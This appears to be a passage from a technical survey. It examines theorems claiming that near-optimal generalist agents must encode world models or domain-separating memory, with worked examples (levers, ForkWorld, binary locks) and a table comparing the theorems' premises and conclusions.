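All the results so far about transition probabilities concern a single environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that must do well in several environments, called domains, without being told which one it is in. For every domain and every goal, the policy's expected discounted reward must be within ε of the best achievable by a policy that knows the domain.

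The theorem concerns a state in which two domains require different actions. Suppose that every nearly optimal policy reaches this state with probability at least ρ, at a fixed step for each domain that is no later than step T. Suppose also that the right actions there are better than the wrong ones by at least g. Yamin and colleagues prove that if

ε < ½ργᵀg,

the policy's memory in that state must have a different probability distribution in each domain. If the distributions were the same, the policy would choose the right actions less than or exactly half the time in at least one domain. It would lose too much reward there to stay within ε of the informed optimum.

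The same reasoning can show that no policy satisfies the premise. If the two domains produce identical observations until the policy reaches the critical state, the policy cannot distinguish them by then, even with unlimited memory. Every policy therefore loses at least ½ργᵀg in one of the domains. The theorem is vacuous unless a policy can identify the domain before reaching that state with sufficiently little regret.

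The original levers fail this condition. The first pull requires different actions in the two environments, and a wrong pull loses 1. At this point nothing has been discounted and every policy is in the same state, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1/2. But a policy that pulls lever 0 first with probability p loses at least 1 − p in one environment and at least p in the other. One of these losses is always at least 1/2, so no policy meets the requirement. Applying the theorem at the second pull doesn't help, because the limit on ε is then even lower. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the switching rule, although the rule has the memory that the theorem would require.

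The same problem affects ForkWorld, the environment that Yamin and colleagues built for their experiments. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork and must reach the end of the upper or lower arm, depending on its goal. The up and down controls work normally in one domain and are swapped in the other, and the corridor gives no clue about which domain the agent is in. An informed optimal policy passes the fork exactly once, so the theorem's condition about reaching the critical state can refer only to the first arrival. The agent cannot yet tell the domains apart at that point, so no policy meets the premise.

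The experimental results fit this analysis. Yamin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first arrival, its accuracy was 0.48, no better than guessing. After agents with memory had tried an arm and returned, it was between 0.97 and 1.00. They describe the first figure as the expected lower limit and treat the second as the separation their theorem requires. But an agent that returns to the fork has already made the detour that an informed policy avoids. Yamin and colleagues don't discuss whether any policy can satisfy the premise once the regret from identifying the domain is counted.

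Memory did help in the ForkWorld experiments. Agents with memory reached the correct end in 75% to 88% of episodes, compared with 19% for a memoryless agent and 100% for a memoryless agent that was given the domain as input. This success rate doesn't penalise a detour if the agent still arrives in time, so it is more lenient than regret relative to the informed optimum.

A small change to ForkWorld would make the premise attainable. Suppose a lamp in the corridor is red in one domain and green in the other, and is out of sight at the fork. A policy could then match the informed optimum exactly, but only by remembering the colour. Theorems of this kind therefore work best when the policy can learn which environment it is in without losing reward and has to use that information later.

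Another solution is to take the best feasible policy as the ideal. With two pulls of the original levers, that policy has an average performance of 1.5. If a policy's memory after the first pull has the same distribution in both environments, its second pull is right half the time on average, so its average performance is 1. Any policy that falls short of the best feasible performance by less than 1/2 must therefore have a memory whose distribution differs between the environments. The switching rule meets this condition because its gap is 0, so the theorem applies to at least one policy.

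Yamin and colleagues also prove that one can approximately reconstruct how a domain responds to the next action if the agent's memory contains enough information to estimate the values of certain additional goals. This result assumes something about the memory as well as about regret, and the assumption has to hold after every history the agent could encounter. That includes its first arrival at the fork, where the same history is possible in two domains that respond in opposite ways. In the experiments, a program that predicted the next position from one agent's memory at the fork was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always predicting the most common outcome.

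### How much an exactly optimal policy reveals

Harwood and colleagues require competence at only one task but assume zero regret. The environment has n fully observed states and m actions, and the task is to maximise a reward that isn't the same in every state. The policy assigns one fixed action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. In every such environment, at least one of them is optimal, so the zero-regret assumption can always be met.

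Before learning anything about the policy, an observer treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Exchanging the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment in which one policy is optimal into one in which another policy is optimal. Because of this symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore reduces the possibilities to a fraction 1/mⁿ of what they were, which provides exactly

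log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. The result holds for total reward over a fixed horizon, for discounted reward and for long-run average reward.

For 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiments of Richens and colleagues, this is about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so an optimal policy for one task leaves nearly everything about them undetermined. The earlier theorems can recover every probability because they assume an agent that is competent at many goals. The calculation does not cover policies whose regret is small but positive.

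### Growth instead of regret

A large enough look-up table can meet any fixed performance requirement in a finite environment. In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Cross therefore ranks policies by how fast their performance grows as the environment grows. The work comes from a Dovetail fellowship, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a talk on it for 7 February.

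The environment is a sequence of finite environments, each containing the previous one. A policy's performance is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting states and goals. A table's performance eventually grows no faster than that of the constant policy that always takes the table's default action. So a policy whose performance grows faster than every constant policy's cannot be a table.

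For example, suppose that the i-th environment contains locks numbered 1 to i. To open a lock, a policy has to enter the lock's number in binary, and a display shows each digit when it is due. A policy that always enters 1 opens only locks 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, which is 19 of the first million. A policy that uses a table for the first 1,000 locks and then always enters 1 opens 1,010. A policy that copies the displayed digit opens all million. The number of locks opened grows in proportion to i for the copying policy, but only logarithmically for the other two.

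The next step assumes that each policy is a finite automaton, which reads its goal and history one symbol at a time and chooses its action according to the state it ends in. If a policy isn't a look-up table, it must choose each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton can process inputs of unlimited length only by revisiting states, so it must contain a loop for each of these two actions. The loops are distinct because they lead to different actions. A similar result holds for automata with a simple form of unlimited memory, called a stack.

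This conclusion describes how the policy is built, and reaching it doesn't require calculating ideal performance. But growth rates are a coarse measure. With the two levers, the performance of both the constant policy and the switching rule grows in proportion to t, so this ranking treats them as equal, whereas a regret filter soon excludes the constant policy. A policy can meet the growth requirement only if the environments make every constant policy's performance grow more slowly than the best achievable. A finite test also can't confirm a growth rate, because a long enough table will match the copying policy throughout the test.

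The theorems differ in these respects:

| Theorem | Ideal | Requirement | Conclusion | Can a policy meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Best policy for each known change | Difference of at most δ after every change | Approximate causal model | Yes |
| Richens and colleagues | Best policy for each goal | At least (1 − δ) times the maximum on every goal | Approximate transition probabilities | Yes, but their trained agents did not |
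| Nayebi, with full observation | Best policy for each goal | Limit on average normalised regret | Transition probabilities that are accurate on average | Yes |
| Yamin and colleagues | Informed optimum in each hidden domain | Difference of at most ε in every domain and for every goal | Memory that separates the domains | Only if it can identify the domain cheaply in advance |
| Harwood and colleagues | Best policy for one reward function | Zero regret | n log₂ m bits about the environment | Yes |
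| Cross | None | Faster growth than every constant policy | At least two loops in the automaton | Depends on the environments |

### What a policy encodes and how it is built

Most of these theorems show what information a policy encodes but not how the policy works, which is the main objection to them as steps towards Altair's theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their theorem implies that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The method for recovering the model uses only the policy's choices, so it produces the same model for any two policies that behave alike.

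This still improves on the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which is often quoted as showing that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem recovers specific probabilities that must be close to the true ones, and a constant policy cannot provide these.

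In a finite environment, a look-up table can list the best action for every combination of goal, current state and progress towards the goal. This table meets the theorem's requirement with δ = 0, so the theorem implies that it contains a world model. The table never calculates or uses a transition probability, but with 50 attempts per goal, anyone can recover one by reading the 51 rows that give the first action for the either-or goals and finding where the action changes.

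Such a table would be enormous, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes notes. A program that stored the transition probabilities and planned with them could be far shorter. Altair's length limit could therefore exclude the table and allow the planner, but none of these theorems includes a length limit. Even with one, the proof would still have to rule out short programs that perform equally well without planning, such as the switching rule.

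The theorems about memory come closer to describing architecture, because they require certain internal states to differ. But a policy that records every observation meets this requirement without summarising or predicting anything. The information that Harwood and colleagues measure could likewise be held in a table. A table that assigns one of m actions to each of n states takes n log₂ m bits to write down, which is exactly the amount of information they prove an optimal policy contains.

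Cross reaches a conclusion about internal structure by assuming that every policy is a finite automaton. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* acknowledges that this structure is still far from that of an agent. The policy that copies digits from a display has the two required loops, one for each digit, but it has no model of the locks and does not compare plans.

One reply is that encoded information must have some physical basis. If a neural network computes the policy, anything recoverable from its behaviour must also be recoverable from its internal activations. Researchers who examine those activations therefore have reason to expect a world model there, though it may not be a separate component or easy to read.

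The opposite error is also possible. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have an accurate world model and still have high regret because it plans badly. Their method can then miss a model that someone examining the agent's activations would find. A filter based on regret would discard this agent, which has one of the parts Altair is looking for, but keep a table that has none of them.
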